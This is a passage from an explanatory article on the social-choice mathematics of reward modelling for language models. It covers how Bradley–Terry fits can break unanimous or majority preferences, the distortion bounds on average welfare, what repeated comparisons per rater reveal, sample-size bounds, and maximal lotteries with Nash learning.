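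A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and, given suitable limits on the parameters, with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Three voters and two features are enough to produce it. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, which most language models use. These are constructed cases. Large groups of raters also seldom agree unanimously, so Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. The theorem then means that a response can score higher than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

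They also show that better-chosen data can make the fit respect every unanimous preference, including those on pairs that nobody compared. This holds if the score is a weighted sum of features and the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction of the feature space and all have the same length. Uniform directions alone aren't enough. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling the differences, but may have to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones to balance the directions. Even when all these conditions hold, the fit can contradict a majority preference.

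*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead corrects the scores directly. It adds a separate correction to each response's score and computes the smallest total correction that makes the ranking respect unanimous preferences, and majority preferences where these don't conflict. Some correction is often unavoidable, for instance when raters prefer a moderate amount of advice and the amount is the model's only feature. But the corrections exist only for responses that raters have judged, so they can't help rank new ones. The paper therefore also fits the weighted sum with a penalty for each pair it ranks wrongly. On one real dataset, this left 16% fewer violations than the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

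### Average welfare

Developers might want to rank responses by how much they benefit people on average. Comparison rates don't contain enough information for this, even if everyone answers exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, consider people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who pick y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). When β is larger, people pick the response with higher utility more reliably.

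Suppose β = 5 and one of many replies is a specialist reply. A fifth of people give it a utility of 1 and every other reply 0. The other four fifths give it 0 and every other reply 0.1. The minority picks the specialist reply over any other 99.3% of the time and the majority picks it 37.8% of the time, so it wins 50% of comparisons overall. Everyone is indifferent among the other replies, so those comparisons also come out at 50%. No rule can identify the specialist reply from these rates, even though its average utility is 0.2 and that of each other reply is 0.08.

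The information is lost because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. The minority's gap is ten times as large as the majority's, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from 50%.

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a method's distortion, the largest possible ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility that the method achieves. If each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, every method has a distortion of at least

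(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.5 for β = 5 and 10 for β = 20. More reliable choices make the worst case worse, because they reveal less about the sizes of the gaps. Always giving the response with the highest Borda score has a distortion above this minimum but at most its square, or 6.4 for β = 5.

Standard RLHF can do much worse when it must also stay close to the starting model, because its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In the example used to prove this, raters mostly compare each of two replies with a very common third reply, and seldom with each other. The starting model hardly ever writes the third reply, so training must choose between the other two using scores that mostly reflect how each compared with the third. Those scores can favour a reply that helps only a tiny minority. The proof depends on this failure of coverage, a large mismatch between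 the replies raters compare and those the starting model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the two match.

Ge and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion under different assumptions. They show that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility if utilities are weighted sums of features and the developer can ask about feature differences in every direction. For each comparison, the developer subtracts the features of the rejected response from those of the chosen one. If the directions are random, the average of these differences over many people points in the same direction as the population's average weights. But the result also assumes that everyone's weight vector has the same length, which means that nobody cares more strongly overall than anyone else. In the specialist example, the minority cares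 far more than the majority, and the developer can't tell this from the comparisons.

### What a second answer adds

Developers may not even want to maximise average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who dislikes inequality would prefer the first. To choose it, the developer needs information about how preferences vary between people.

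One comparison per person can't show how much people disagree, or about what. If raters pick A over B half the time, they may all be indifferent, or half may love A and the other half love B. Ge and colleagues give a more general version, in which half the population likes sympathy exactly as much as the other half dislikes it, and nobody cares about anything else. Every comparison then splits evenly, as it would if people were divided over length instead. But a medium-length reply with a lot of sympathy would divide only the first population.

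Two comparisons per person distinguish the two populations, as they did with the terse and expansive raters, because each person's answers consistently follow sympathy in the first population and length in the second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person determine the whole distribution of weights in the population, again assuming weighted sums and questions in every direction. Single answers determine only the odd-order averages of the weights, such as the mean. The products of two answers by the same person determine the even-order averages, such as the variance. According to Halpern and colleagues, Chidambaram and others reached a similar conclusion for people who choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

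This result assumes unlimited data, and estimating fine details of the distribution takes many more people than estimating the average. In practice, developers need to record which answers came from the same person, and Ge and colleagues note that preference datasets typically don't. They also show that a single graded comparison per person, which records whether the preference is strong, is enough for almost any definition of "strong". This requires the developer to control both how much the two responses differ and in which direction.

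Asking for the best of three responses can also help. Carol's taste changes from evening to evening, and in every pair from A, B and the near-copy B′ she picks each response 50% of the time. Three unrelated responses of equal strength would give the same result. Only her choices among all three show that B and B′ appeal to her on the same evenings. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Cherapanamjeri and others that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three choices identify essentially everything about how such preferences vary together.

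Response times could provide some of the missing information about how strong preferences are. People tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference, so in the specialist example the minority should answer quickly and the majority slowly. Halpern and colleagues cite two papers by Echenique and others that use response times in this way. An interface can record response times without extra work for the rater, but when the rater is comparing texts, a slow answer may only mean that the replies were long.

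### Generalising from a sample of people and issues

Developers never see the exact comparison rates, because they ask only a sample of people about a sample of pairs. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) analyses this as a problem of political representation, like a jury deciding on behalf of a population. The population has views on many yes-or-no issues, and each data point is one random person's view on one random issue. For a reward model, an issue is a pair of responses. A mechanism must choose one collective answer for every issue, and the combination of answers must come from a limited class, such as the rankings that a particular reward model can express.

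Let V be the VC dimension of this class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every combination in the class agrees with the sampled views about as often as it agrees with the views of the whole population, to within ε, if the number of sampled views is at least

(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)),

where c is a constant. Choosing the combination that agrees with the most sampled views therefore comes within 2ε of the best possible agreement with the population. For a weighted sum of 1,000 features, with ε and δ both 0.05, the formula gives about 5 million views, leaving out the constant. Such bounds are usually very pessimistic, but this one shows that neither the number of people in the population nor the number of possible texts matters directly. The views must be independent, however, so a hundred answers from one rater don't count as a hundred draws from the population.

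Qiu's rule is also a different voting rule from Borda's. In the example with A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C agrees with 73% of views if all pairs are equally common, while the Bradley–Terry ranking, B, A, C, agrees with 67%. The majority supports A, B, C on every pair, so that ranking agrees with the most views however often each pair comes up. Collecting more data would never reconcile the two methods, because they have different targets.

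When issues have three or more possible outcomes, Qiu proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a famous result in voting theory from 1951. If every ranking of the outcomes is allowed, no mechanism that works from samples can meet three requirements with near certainty as the sample grows:

- It respects unanimous preferences.
- Its order of two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two.
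- It settles on an order for any two outcomes unless the population is evenly split.

Borda's rule violates the second requirement, because people's opinions of C can move B ahead of A. Restricting which rankings are allowed can sometimes make the requirements compatible. Qiu gives an exact condition for this, based on whether the restrictions favour some outcomes over others in a cycle.

### Majority cycles and lotteries

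Following the majority on every pair worked in the last example because the majorities formed a ranking. Majorities don't always form one, even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Suppose 40% of raters rank the replies A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Erin's preferences formed a cycle because of how she made decisions, but this cycle comes entirely from combining different people's rankings. Any single ranking must go against at least one of these majorities. If the pool contains equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the replies B, A, C, which goes against the 65% who prefer A to B.

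A maximal lottery replaces the ranking with a probability for each response. Define the margin M(y, z) as the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A distribution p is a maximal lottery if, for every response z in the set,

Σ p(y) · M(y, z) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all responses y. A response drawn from p then wins at least as often as it loses, on average, against any response or mixture of responses. Such a distribution always exists for a finite set. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins here are 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A, so the lottery gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%.

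If one response beats each of the others by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. In the original example, with groups of 60% and 40%, it picks A no matter how often C appears in the pool. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change their combined probability, but a near-duplicate can still displace the original. If 51% of raters prefer a slightly reworded A to the original, and the reworded version also beats B and C, the lottery always picks the reworded version.

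Nash learning aims for a maximal lottery when nothing ties the language model to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has the lowest possible distortion for methods that see one comparison per person. This holds for any pool that gives every pair some chance of appearing. It also holds when the model must stay close to its starting point, if we compare it only with other models under the same limit. The guarantee assumes accurate comparison rates for every pair, but a model has to predict the rates for pairs that nobody has judged. A pairwise model needs more data for this than a model that gives each response a single score.

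A lottery can also look odd to the people who receive its replies. In the cycle above, it picks C more often than B, although 75% of raters prefer B to C. It does this because C beats A, the most likely reply, while B loses to A. A lottery also doesn't rank the responses it never picks. If it always picks A, then B and C both get a probability of zero, even if every rater prefers B to C. A developer who has to withdraw A, perhaps because it contains an error, would have to go back to the comparisons to choose between B and C.
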